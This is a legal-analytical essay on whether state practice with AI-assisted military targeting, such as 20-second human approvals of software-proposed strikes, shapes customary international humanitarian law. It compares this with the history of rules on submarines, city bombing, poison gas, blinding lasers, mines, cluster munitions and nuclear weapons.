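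Regular conduct does not create a customary duty if states think they are free to stop, so the formal approvals in Gaza and Iran do not by themselves establish a rule requiring human approval. In a case between Portugal and India over the passage of troops and armed police, Portugal argued that the British and Indian authorities had always given permission. The ICJ held that this made no difference because they had been entitled to refuse. The same applies to an army whose officers approve every strike if its government regards this as a choice. Admiral Cooper's promise, in a video update on 11 March 2026, that humans would always make the final decisions is also weak evidence of a duty, because it described a policy and not a legal obligation.

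According to the International Law Commission, a state's practice may also lose its value as evidence for a rule if the state says at the time that no such rule exists. Israel told the Geneva negotiators that IHL does not require a human determination for each use of an autonomous weapon. That statement makes it harder to treat Israeli officers' approvals as evidence of a legal duty to review each target, although Israel was not discussing decision-support software.

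### A 20-second approval and three explanations

Suppose a program lists a man as a militant and an officer takes 20 seconds to approve a strike on his home. The officer checks only that the target is male, without opening the intelligence file. The strike kills the man and six relatives, and he turns out to have been a civil defence worker. A newspaper publishes the officer's account, and other governments ask for an explanation.

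The attackers already had a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, but a separate duty for a person to review each target is only a possible rule. The government's answer affects the two differently.

**The government denies the officer's account.** It says that an analyst examined the file independently. The IDF responded similarly to the reports about Lavender. The denial supports the duty to verify, because the government is claiming to have met it. It supports a duty to review each target only if the government adds that the law requires such a review. It also keeps the 20-second check from becoming a precedent, since the government has not claimed that so short a check was lawful. The denial has these effects even if it is false, although a false denial makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

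The American response to the Minab school strike had a similar effect. Chatham House reports that the Trump administration first blamed Iran, without giving evidence, and later said it was investigating. Neither answer amounts to a claim that commanders may attack a building because it appears on an old list of military sites.

**The government says that a human decided and the law was met.** It may not say how long the decision took. The IDF, quoted by Chatham House, has described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process", and Cooper's promise was equally general. Such statements support the idea that people are responsible for attacks and make the final decision, but they do not specify how much the person must know.

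Alternatively, the government might admit the 20-second checks and defend them by saying that the program had proved 90 per cent accurate and that there were too many targets for longer checks to be feasible. This still confirms the duty to verify, because the government relies on a limit within that duty. But it also proposes a meaning for "feasible", and if other states accept that meaning, later armies can rely on it. The Nicaragua doctrine therefore protects the existence of a rule much better than it protects the standard the rule sets. The IDF has not made this argument, because it denies that its officers worked this way.

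**The government claims a right to strike without review.** It says that its program makes fewer mistakes than its officers, so nobody needs to check the results. This is strong evidence against a duty to review each target, because the government's conduct and its stated view of the law both contradict such a duty. The claim would not change the existing duty to verify targets unless other states shared it, and their protests would help preserve that duty.

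| Government's answer | Existing duty to verify targets | Possible duty to review each target | How much checking is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It did not happen" | Confirms it | Little effect, unless the government says the law requires review | Sets no precedent for 20 seconds |
| "A human decided and the law was met" | Confirms it | Slight support for formal approval | Lowers the standard if the government defends the 20 seconds and others accept this |
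| "We need no review" | Challenges it, without changing it alone | Helps to block it | Removes human checking if other states agree |

Officials' public answers about real strikes fall mostly in the first two rows. The legal statements closest to the third row are those of Israel and the United States about autonomous weapons. Governments' statements about the law are therefore the main obstacle to a duty to review each target, since officials give assurances that people decided on the strikes themselves.

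### How a low standard could take hold

A government that wanted to weaken the duty to verify could try to show that states had agreed on a looser reading of Additional Protocol I. The International Law Commission accepts, in separate conclusions on treaties, that practice can settle what a treaty means, but only if it shows that all the parties agree. Not every party has to take part in the practice, since silence can sometimes count as acceptance, but a conflicting position from one party normally prevents agreement.

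This would be a difficult route for targeting software. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, so their strikes in Iran and Gaza cannot show what its parties agree on. Differences in how the parties act also don't prove that they disagree about the law, because they may all think the treaty leaves each army some discretion. If one army spends three minutes on a target and another spends an hour, both may regard the time as a matter for the commander.

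The standard could fall more easily through everyday judgements, since what other commanders usually do affects what lawyers consider reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that fast, large-scale targeting may become the baseline for judging "feasible precautions" and "excessive" harm. Software proposes targets faster, and officers increasingly approve them without questioning the underlying intelligence. As this becomes normal, careful checks can start to seem unreasonably slow.

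Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that the United States aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If officers spent 20 seconds on each target, six of them could approve them all. Three minutes each would take 50 officers working at the same time, and an hour each would take 1,000. An army that builds such a system without adding reviewers has in effect decided how much checking is practicable. The same reports put the early strikes on Iran at about 5,000 targets in 96 hours. That figure is hard to reconcile with Cooper's total of just over 5,500 on the twelfth day.

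An ordinary legal review of new weapons may not catch the problem. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass one, because the difficulty lies less in their design than in how an army uses them. Published doctrine does not always specify how much human control is required. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, Australia's published doctrine does not adopt any of the competing formulas for human control, although the reasonable-commander test still applies. Where doctrine leaves this open, officers are likely to learn how much is enough from their colleagues and superiors.

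Human Rights Watch objects that an army cannot create its own time pressure and then use it to excuse a poor check. The objection is strong in the 20-second example, because the man was at home and the army could have waited. It is weaker when the enemy creates the time pressure, for instance when a missile launcher is about to fire. Human Rights Watch cites the text of the law and academic writing, not a court ruling on targeting software, so its argument would carry more weight if governments adopted it. The organisation asks them to explain in their doctrine how they will keep protecting civilians when they use AI.

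Citing press reports and a Sky documentary, Woodcock and Dorsey write that American intelligence staff knew parts of the target database relevant to the Minab strike were out of date. A former analyst said internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but many records had gone far longer without review. If relying on such a database became normal, a commander could more easily call an attack on a school a reasonable mistake. But the law also considers what the commander should have known, and the analysts' warnings would count against that defence.

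The evidence is incomplete. The account of the database relies heavily on one former analyst, and by mid-July the Pentagon had issued no official statement on the strike. The neglect the analyst described was also a human failure. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turned bad records into strikes faster and left fewer chances to notice the error, not that it created the faulty intelligence.

### Can practice set a standard without becoming law?

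Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations, argues that the ways states design and use weapons already set a standard for human control, although no customary rule has formed. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) distinguishes the legal order (treaties, custom and other formal standards) from a wider set of shared and often unspoken ideas about appropriate behaviour. Engineers, commanders and operators repeat choices first made for efficiency until those choices seem normal and proper.

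Bode's main evidence comes from air defence. In the 1960s, armed forces feared that crews could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so designers automated more of the work. On the French Crotale system, software handles detection and tracking, and the operator has a short time to override the system's choice of sensor. At least 89 states now operate air defences with some automation. Bode and a colleague catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems and closely studied four that had been involved in notorious failures.

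Researchers found that operators had gone from actively controlling systems to supervising them. An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours and then only seconds to decide whether to fire. The system is often too complex for the operator to understand why it has identified something as a threat. The operator may formally keep the final decision but have little basis for making it.

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument to loitering munitions and decision-support systems. The anti-personnel munitions Bode examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours, so the situation may change after launch. Many appear able to strike without human approval, even if their makers say an operator makes the decision. With decision-support software, people still approve strikes, but they have less time and may trust the machine too much. Bode concludes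 that states have come to accept a reduced form of human control as "appropriate" without ever deciding to.

A lawyer who follows the International Law Commission's approach would reply that none of this is law. Navies automated their guns to stop missiles, not because they thought the law permitted or required a particular amount of human control. Other states often cannot see how crews work. Firing at an incoming missile is also a poor precedent for bombing a family home, since custom requires comparable cases. If habit alone could create a legal standard, an army's repeated violations could change the law.

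Bode accepts in the 2023 article that such practices are not uniform or widespread enough to form custom, and that states do not consistently express a legal belief about them, but disagrees about how much this matters.

Bode chose the four systems because they had failed, so they show how control can break down but not how often it does. In one of the failures, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected a correct reading from the ship's system. That case supports Bode's concern about stress and complexity more than any claim that operators defer to machines. Widespread use also does not prove that governments think reduced control is appropriate in general, since they may tolerate it only where a person would be too slow.

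Bode's argument is more convincing for open standards than for fixed prohibitions. Habit would not make it lawful to attack civilians deliberately. But "feasible" and "reasonable" refer to what people can practicably do, so habits can affect their meaning without any new customary rule. Bode writes that hidden practices may gradually change how people understand core provisions of IHL, or may continue alongside those provisions and make them matter less.

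Military practice can also enter formal law through diplomacy. Bode, who attended the Geneva talks between 2017 and 2021, found that states sometimes praised existing air defences as a model of direct, meaningful human control. Such praise is an official statement about how much control is enough, and a lawyer can use it as evidence. Singapore also argued from air defence in the negotiations in September 2026.

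The public debate may also lower expectations. Shoker and Dorsey argue that the "red lines" AI companies promote set a remarkably low bar because they focus on extremes such as fully autonomous weapons. If people argue mainly about weapons with no human involvement, having a person approve a list of targets can look like a sufficient safeguard.

### What secret practice can count for

Much of what Bode describes happens out of sight, and purely secret conduct cannot create custom. Lawyers disagree about conduct that leaks. The International Law Commission requires only that other states know about it. Aronsson-Storrier, in *Publicity in International Law-Making*, contrasts this with a 2000 report by the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers. The Association concluded that a secret act probably does not count, even after it is discovered, unless the state tries to justify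 it in legal terms. The ICRC's study of customary IHL accepted practice that a state had disclosed only to the ICRC in confidence. Aronsson-Storrier finds this surprising, because other states would have no chance to react.

Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden*, a two-part article on espionage, supports the stricter view. If a government does not acknowledge leaked conduct as its own, it has not claimed that the conduct was lawful, so other states have no claim to accept or reject. Aronsson-Storrier would replace the vague publicity requirement with two conditions, that people know about the conduct and that the state acknowledges it.

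The Gaza reports meet these conditions only in part. Israel and the United States acknowledge using targeting software, but Israel denies that its checks are hasty and the United States does not disclose how long its officers spend on each target. Under the stricter view, public statements that humans make the decisions can count towards custom, but the alleged poor checks cannot. Under the Commission's view, they might count if other states knew of them, but it would still be hard to show that anyone accepted them as lawful.

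Secrecy also weakens the case for a strong rule. An army that spends hours on every target but classifies its procedures adds almost no support for a duty of careful review. But secrecy does not prove that a state believes it is breaking the law. Aronsson-Storrier points out that states also conceal operations for tactical reasons, to limit diplomatic tension or to protect trade. An army may classify its checking procedures simply because they would help an enemy avoid attack.

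A state that shares a targeting system or headquarters with an ally can learn how the ally reviews targets, even if neither publishes the details. Under the Commission's approach, this knowledge could make the ally's conduct relevant to custom, and the state's silence about it would then matter more than the silence of a government without access.

### Have other states accepted it by staying silent?

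Many governments have condemned the civilian deaths in Gaza, but those protests do not necessarily concern how officers chose the targets. A protest counts directly against a low standard of review only if governments object to the review itself, for example on the ground that a 20-second check does not satisfy the duty to verify. Governments may make such objections privately, so a shortage of published protests does not prove that they kept quiet.

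The most direct public objections to the software have come from campaigners. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), written for the advocacy group Article 36, calls on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until new rules exist. Human Rights Watch has called for a similar moratorium. US Senate Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped select the school in Minab. None of these is a protest by a state, although each might lead a government to take a position.

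Silence counts as acceptance only if the circumstances called for a response and the silent state knew enough to give one. In the Beagle Channel arbitration between Argentina and Chile, Chile had publicly exercised authority over disputed islands, and Argentina knew about it. Because Chile could only have been relying on the two countries' treaty, the tribunal could treat Argentina's silence as some confirmation of Chile's reading of it.

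Targeting software rarely produces such a clear case. Governments have had time to respond to the April 2024 reports about Lavender, but Israel denied the allegations rather than claiming that hasty approvals were lawful. In the Iran campaign, Cooper's public assurance made no legal claim about short checks that other governments could oppose. At most, a government that heard it and said nothing accepted that humans should make the final decision.

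It also matters which state stays silent. A state whose own civilians die in AI-assisted strikes has a much stronger reason to respond than one on another continent. But if it is protesting against the whole war, its failure to mention the software means little. Silence is similarly hard to interpret on targeted killing by drone, where many governments have avoided taking a position. Some scholars read it as tacit support and others as no evidence at all, while Bode thinks it only adds to the uncertainty.

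Silence is currently weak evidence that states have accepted 20-second checks as enough. That would change if a government openly defended very short checks. Other governments would then know both the facts and the legal claim, and those that wanted a higher standard would have good reason to say so. Their silence over several similar episodes could help to establish the lower standard.

### Is there already a custom on AI targeting?

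In a 2025 analysis on the International Law Blog, Biglarbeigi and Safari conclude that no customary rule governs AI-based targeting. They reason that only a handful of states develop and potentially use such systems, and that states are deeply divided over whether to adopt a binding treaty.

The small number of states using the software does not settle whether a customary rule is forming. The International Law Commission looks for practice among states that have had an opportunity to apply the supposed rule, and it allows that a few may be enough if the others accept their practice as law. States that cannot afford the software are not deliberately abstaining, and the number of users is growing. A stronger objection to the claim that a rule is forming is that the states with experience of the software have not stated a common legal position on how people must check its proposals.

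At least for autonomous weapons, the division over a treaty is also a weak reason. Biglarbeigi and Safari contrast the Non-Aligned Movement, many of whose members want a binding instrument, with other large developing countries that resist one. But states can disagree about a treaty and still agree about existing law. India opposes immediate negotiations, yet it joined the September 2026 consensus that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law.

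It does not create a custom for programs such as Lavender, which the negotiations did not directly address. Biglarbeigi and Safari partly blur this distinction. They mention that Lavender has been described as a "smart database" whose results people review, but they also say it can make final decisions with little or no human intervention.

Biglarbeigi and Safari's conclusion is therefore right for decision-support software, but mainly because governments have not said what the law requires or permits when an officer reviews the software's proposals. As they stress, the general rules still apply. A court judging the 20-second approval would not need a customary rule specific to AI. It could ask whether the officer could feasibly have opened the file, and other armies' practice in checking such targets would probably influence its answer.

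## How did practice make or break earlier weapons rules?

In 1946 the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried the leaders of Nazi Germany, found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the written law of submarine warfare. It did not punish him for those violations, because the British and American navies had fought in much the same way.

States have tried to restrict many weapons and ways of using them, but armed forces have obeyed only some of these restrictions. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary IHL sets out the current law for most of the important cases. The US government disputes the study's method, and US objections matter most for rules based on treaties and speeches.

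### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the traditional law of naval warfare, a warship normally had to take a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. The London Protocol of 1936 applied this rule to submarines. The only exceptions were for ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather, nearby land or another vessel made them safe. Anyone who knew the facts of a sinking could usually tell whether the warship's captain had obeyed the rule.

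A submarine that obeyed the Protocol lost most of its military value. It was slow and easy to sink on the surface, and a merchant ship could radio for help. The submarine also had no room for another ship's crew.

During the First World War, Germany had sunk merchant ships without warning in zones it had declared closed to shipping, and Britain did the same in retaliation. States wrote the Protocol knowing this. Germany then joined it, according to the Nuremberg judgment on the history website PHDN. In the Second World War, German submarines again sank ships on sight. On 8 May 1940, the British Admiralty announced that its forces would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The US Navy waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war and sank more than a thousand Japanese merchant ships.

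Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, told the Tribunal in writing that Japan's surprise attacks had justified the American campaign. Dönitz's lawyer relied on military necessity and on gaps in the law. In Harvard Law School's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), he explained that German commanders wanted to keep the enemy unsure which weapon had caused its losses. Elsewhere in the transcript, he argued that the naval powers had dropped a 1922 proposal to prosecute breaches when they agreed on the rules in 1930.

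The judges treated British and neutral ships differently. Britain had armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarine positions and, from October 1939, ordered them to ram U-boats if possible. According to the passage that PHDN reproduces, the Tribunal thought this made the ships part of the navy's warning network, and it would not hold Dönitz guilty of attacking them. But it found that he had broken the Protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships in the declared zones, because the Protocol made no exception for such zones. The Tribunal also rejected the danger of rescuing survivors as an excuse. A captain who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope".

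The Tribunal nevertheless said it had not based Dönitz's sentence on these breaches, citing the Admiralty's order and Nimitz's answers, as PHDN's text shows. Dönitz served ten years for other crimes.

The Protocol is still in force, but the practice of both wars affected which ships it protects. The ICRC study did not research the law of naval warfare, because lawyers and naval experts had recently restated it in the San Remo Manual of 1994. Under the manual, submarines must follow the same rules as surface ships. But an enemy merchant ship becomes a lawful target if it sails in a convoy with warships, helps the enemy gather intelligence or carries enough weapons to damage a warship. States kept the rule but accepted exceptions that would cover many merchant ships in a major war.

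### Bombing cities

In the winter of 1922–23, a commission of lawyers from six countries met in The Hague and drafted rules for air warfare. The rules would have banned bombing intended to terrorise civilians and limited attacks to listed military objectives, such as troops, depots and important arms factories. Far from the fighting on land, crews would have been barred from bombing a town as such, and from attacking a military objective if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Governments never adopted the draft.

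Governments did accept the main principle that bombers should not target civilians. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told parliament that international law prohibited deliberate attacks on civilians and that pilots had to be able to identify their military targets. When war began in 1939, Britain, France and Germany told President Roosevelt that they would not bomb civilians if their enemies also refrained.

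This restraint lasted less than a year. Germany bombed Warsaw, Rotterdam and London. A 1941 British review found that only about a third of the crews that claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the air staff directed Bomber Command to concentrate its attacks on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. In March 1945 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed around 100,000 people.

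Governments seldom publicly claimed a right to kill civilians. They called their raids reprisals, or said they were aiming at factories and docks. British ministers told parliament the targets were always military. President Truman described Hiroshima as a military base. These statements preserved the principle that only military objectives were lawful targets, but the raids made it almost meaningless, since nearly every large city contained a factory or a railway yard. The Nuremberg Tribunal convicted nobody for bombing cities, which the Allies had done on a larger scale than Germany.

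The law recovered slowly. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 said little about bombing. Additional Protocol I of 1977 prohibited attacks that treat several separate military objectives in a city as a single target, and the ICRC study found that this prohibition had become customary. By then more accurate weapons had made the rule easier to obey, and public opinion had turned against area bombing. Wartime practice did not permanently destroy the rule, but states took more than thirty years to write down a detailed version, and the rule did little to protect people living in the cities during the war.

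### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not ban stockpiles, and many states joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so for them it was a promise not to use gas first.

Several states broke that promise or ignored the ban. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and Syria used it against its own people during its civil war. The main European powers held large stocks throughout the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield.

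Egypt and Syria denied their gas attacks. Italy eventually defended its use of gas as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, and Iraq's foreign minister said in 1988 that Iran had used gas first. By making these excuses, Italy and Iraq accepted that gas was normally forbidden. This fits the ICJ's reasoning in *Nicaragua* that a state helps to confirm a rule when it invokes an exception to it.

The only important dispute over what the 1925 ban covered concerned tear gas. The United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and argued that the ban covered neither. This argument could have narrowed the ban. But states later prohibited tear gas as a method of warfare in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and the ICRC study found that this prohibition had also become customary law.

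According to the ICRC's *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*, which cites Rule 74 of the study, the ban on using chemical weapons now binds every state and armed group, including those outside the 1993 convention. The humanitarian organisation Diakonia also describes the 1925 Protocol as customary law. International bodies have unanimously condemned any use of these weapons by anyone as illegal. The book chapter *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors* notes that the legal basis for such sweeping statements is not immediately obvious, particularly for armed groups, which cannot join the treaties.

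Gas was also easier to give up than the submarine. Troops with masks and protective clothing could often survive it, the wind could carry it back, and the enemy could retaliate. Breaches left evidence, so a government could not always hide an attack by denying it. UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons against Iranian troops in 1984 and of sarin near Damascus in 2013.

### Blinding lasers

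Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By the 1980s several were also developing lasers that could destroy eyesight. In an opinion reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, American military lawyers concluded that using lasers against people would be lawful. They did not regard blinding an enemy soldier as unnecessary suffering, since an army may kill him.

The ICRC publicly denounced blinding as a method of warfare in May 1995. That September, Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) called for a ban and discussed weapons under development in the United States. The Pentagon changed its policy the same month to renounce lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

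In October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. It prohibits lasers specifically designed, as one of their combat functions, to blind people permanently, and forbids states to transfer them. Armies using other lasers need only take feasible precautions against blinding people. The protocol does not cover blindness as a side effect of legitimate uses, such as attacking optical equipment. The military powers kept the lasers they needed, and none of them had relied on the banned type in war.

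The ICRC study found in Rule 86 that the ban on blinding laser weapons was already customary. In *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) acknowledge that the treaty was recent, but explain that the custom grew out of negotiating and adopting it. The ICJ had accepted in *North Sea* that custom could form this way.

There was no battlefield practice with blinding lasers, so the finding that the ban on them binds all states relies on states having held back deliberately. Most states had never had such a weapon, so their restraint shows little. The restraint of the states that were developing them is much stronger evidence, but those that joined the protocol may only have been keeping a treaty promise. The finding therefore depends on how much weight one gives to official statements. No state has tested the ban by using a blinding laser in war and claiming a right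 to do so.

### Anti-personnel mines

In the mid-1990s, states negotiating in the CCW agreed to only modest limits on mines because the main users could block stronger ones. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The treaty's members promised never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and the treaty allows no reservations. By 2026 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and for years even the major powers outside the treaty had largely avoided using such mines.

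This restraint did not create a customary ban. In *Landmines (Rules 81–83)*, part of the ICRC study, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) found that the law requires "particular care" to limit the indiscriminate effects of landmines, including anti-personnel mines used by states that have not accepted a total ban. They also found duties to record where the mines are and to remove them, or help others remove them, after the fighting ends. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law similarly describes mines as restricted but not prohibited, and the 1997 treaty as binding only its members.

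According to an article on the law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the wider ban on mines had not become custom when 32 states were still outside the treaty, because many of those states had used mines and representatives of Cuba, Pakistan, Israel and Korea had claimed a right to use them for national security. Some states also rejected the ban's customary status at a 2017 meeting of the International Criminal Court's member states. Like the ICRC, the article describes the ban as "emerging custom".

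Withdrawals from the treaty have since weakened that emerging rule. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all close to Russia, left citing the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Poland's departure, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. Leaving a treaty does not release a state from customary law, so withdrawing to be able to use mines again makes sense only if a government believes that custom does not forbid them. Such withdrawals are clearer evidence of legal opinion than years of quiet restraint by states that never joined.

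The Mine Ban Treaty prevents a state at war from completing its withdrawal until the war ends, and Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. Canada, the UN and legal experts say that the treaty does not allow suspension. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine, Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran had used mines.

The treaty still binds 162 states, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during the monitor's latest reporting period. Droege and Brehm (2025), both ICRC lawyers, argue in *Anti-personnel mines* that the military case for the weapon ignores how it performs in battle and the harm it causes. They may be right, but a government that believes mines will help it survive an invasion can prevent a general rule from forming.

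### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people for decades. A 2008 convention bans them for its members, which do not include the United States, Russia, China, Israel or Ukraine. The ICRC study appeared three years before states adopted the convention, so the study contains no separate rule on cluster munitions.

Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions. When the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023, it emphasised that few of the bomblets would fail to explode and that Ukraine had promised not to fire them into cities. The United States was thus accepting limits on how armies use the weapon, but not a ban on it. International judges had reasoned similarly when they convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces fired cluster rockets at Zagreb in 1995. They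 convicted him because firing such an inaccurate weapon at a populated city from that distance was indiscriminate, not because international law banned every cluster munition.

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 member countries but describes the treaty as under pressure and civilian casualties as rising. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports new threats of states buying and spreading the weapon. In September 2026 the ICRC's *The humanitarian case for universalizing the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2026) urged every state to join. This appeal would be much less necessary if the ban already bound states outside the convention.

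### Nuclear weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. When the ICJ considered the legality of nuclear weapons in its 1996 advisory opinion, opponents of the weapons argued that this abstention showed that states believed using them was unlawful. Nuclear powers and their allies replied that they had never given up the right to use them, and that circumstances justifying their use had not arisen.

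The Court would not infer a ban from the fact that states had not used nuclear weapons. It pointed out that several states had followed a policy of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to use nuclear weapons in response, throughout the Cold War and afterwards. A belief that the weapons were illegal might be emerging, but it conflicted with what the Court called "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". By 11 votes to 3, the judges found no comprehensive and universal ban in either custom or treaty.

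Nuclear-armed states built missiles, sent submarines on patrol and published doctrines that assumed they could lawfully use nuclear weapons. This readiness was enough to stop a rule against their use from forming. Although these states were in the minority, they prevailed because their conduct was consistent with their legal statements.

Nuclear weapons were regulated even without a specific ban. The International Court of Justice held that using them would generally violate international humanitarian law, but it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split 7–7 on the paragraph containing both findings, and the president's casting vote decided it. The ICRC study set out no rule on nuclear weapons because the Court had so recently addressed the question.

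A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons for its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Yusupov reports that those states increased spending on their arsenals in 2026, so the practice the Court identified has continued.

### Whose practice counts?

For blinding lasers and much of the rest of weapons law, the ICRC study had to rely on treaties, manuals and official statements. Bellinger and Haynes (2007), who were the senior lawyers of the State Department and the Pentagon, challenged this in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross*. They accepted that many rules in the study were customary but thought the evidence for others was too thin.

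Bellinger and Haynes objected to the study's reliance on written material partly because they doubted what such material proves. A state might support a UN resolution, or decline to block a consensus, for reasons unrelated to law. A military manual often repeats a treaty that already binds the state, or sets out a policy that goes further than the law requires. The United States applies its manuals in civil wars as well as in wars between states, but does not accept that it is legally bound to do so. They also said that the study gave too little weight to states that had not joined a treaty and acted against it, and to states with the most experience of war.

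Bellinger and Haynes also objected to the study's treatment of *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice. The study stated that dense enough practice generally contains this belief, so there is usually no need to prove it separately. Bellinger and Haynes insisted on separate proof. They added that even a treaty every state had joined would not automatically be custom, since states might have joined because they thought no rule existed without it.

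In 2007, John Bellinger and William Haynes responded for the US government to the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary humanitarian law. One of the four rules they examined in detail prohibited using bullets that explode within the human body against people. They argued that the study had stated the ban too broadly and had overlooked how armies had used exploding ammunition.

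In *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, Henckaerts (2005), who led the project, had already defended a wider understanding of practice that included official statements as well as physical acts. The study counted the states developing blinding lasers as specially affected. Henckaerts answered the American criticism in the same issue of the ICRC's journal that published it.

The International Law Commission later agreed with the United States that practice and legal conviction must be proved separately, and with the ICRC that statements count as practice. The US objections do little to weaken the ban on gas, which users have repeatedly denied breaking, or the study's cautious rule on mines. They weaken Rule 86 more, because the case for a customary ban on blinding lasers rests on a recent treaty and an absence of use.

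The American objection about experience of war also leaves out some of the states with the most at stake. Laos, which hosted the cluster munition convention's third review conference in September 2026, is among the countries most affected by these weapons, according to Xinhua's *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos* (2026). It has little influence on how armies use cluster munitions but a strong interest in whether the law prohibits them.

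Under the American method, the consensus on AI targeting that diplomats reached in Geneva in September 2026 would count for less, and what armies do in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran would count for more. But if legal belief cannot be inferred from practice, thousands of hastily approved strikes do not show that states regard hasty approval as lawful.

### Which rules held?

| Case | What the rule limits | Military value to users | Could outsiders detect a breach? | What users said | Customary law today |
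|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | How captains attack merchant ships | High | Often, though not always who did it | The ships were armed, or the enemy did it first | Rule remains, but covers fewer ships in a major war |
| City bombing | How air forces choose targets | Commanders thought it high | Yes | The targets were military, or it was a reprisal | Banned, in stronger terms than in 1939 |
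| Poison gas | Use of the weapon | Limited against protected troops | Often, from injuries and residues | Denial, or retaliation | Banned for everyone |
| Blinding lasers | Use of the weapon | Low | Probably, from eye injuries | Nothing, since nobody used them in war | Banned, according to the ICRC study |
| Anti-personnel mines | Possession and use, by treaty | Considerable on a long land border | Yes, because mines stay in the ground | National security requires them | Duty of care, with a ban "emerging" |
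| Cluster munitions | Possession and use, by treaty | Considerable | Yes, from unexploded bomblets | Careful use is lawful | General targeting rules only |
| Nuclear weapons | Possession and use, by treaty | Very high as a deterrent | Yes | Self-defence may justify them | No specific ban |

A weapon's military value best predicts whether states accepted a general ban on it. They accepted bans on gas and blinding lasers, which they could easily replace with other weapons, but not on nuclear weapons, mines or cluster munitions, which some governments thought essential. Military value can change, however, as it did for city bombing when weapons became more accurate, and for mines when Russia invaded Ukraine. The explanation also risks being circular, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a weapon armies gave up was never very useful.

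Visible breaches helped to preserve the ban on gas because other governments could investigate and condemn them. Visibility matters most when a government still wants to appear to comply. It does not help if the government is willing to defend the practice, even if everyone can see the results, as with the ruins of Hamburg and Tokyo, or knows which states are involved, as with nuclear weapons.

A precise rule is not necessarily safer than a vague one, but it is more likely to be broken openly than stretched by interpretation. The London Protocol was far more exact than the 1923 air rules, yet captains broke it throughout the Second World War. Its precision still had some effect, because the judges at Nuremberg could identify which sinkings were unlawful, even though they imposed no sentence for them. Air forces could claim to obey the vaguer rule on "military objectives" while stretching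 it to cover whole districts.

It also matters, though less than it may appear, whether a rule bans a weapon or governs how it is used. A ban on gas is easy to understand and any use breaches it, whereas applying a rule on manner of use requires finding out what the crew knew and did. But bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons have not become general, while the prohibition on attacking civilians, which governs only how armies use their weapons, is among the firmest rules of custom. Seven cases are too few to separate these features properly, especially as the two weapons successfully banned were also of limited value.

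### Where AI targeting fits

Campaigners would most like to repeat the ban on blinding lasers, because states adopted it before any army depended on the weapon. It is too late to do the same for targeting software. The United States and Israel have used it in thousands of strikes and credit it with a large increase in the number of targets they can hit, and no government is proposing to give it up.

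The 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers is a closer precedent for a narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people. There is little firm evidence that armies have relied on such weapons, apart from mines. Like the protocol, the ICRC's proposal would leave armies much of the related technology, including missile defences. But soldiers without blinding lasers had other ways to kill the same enemy, whereas a drone that can find its own targets keeps working when jamming cuts off its pilot. Ukraine and Russia both have strong reasons to want that ability.

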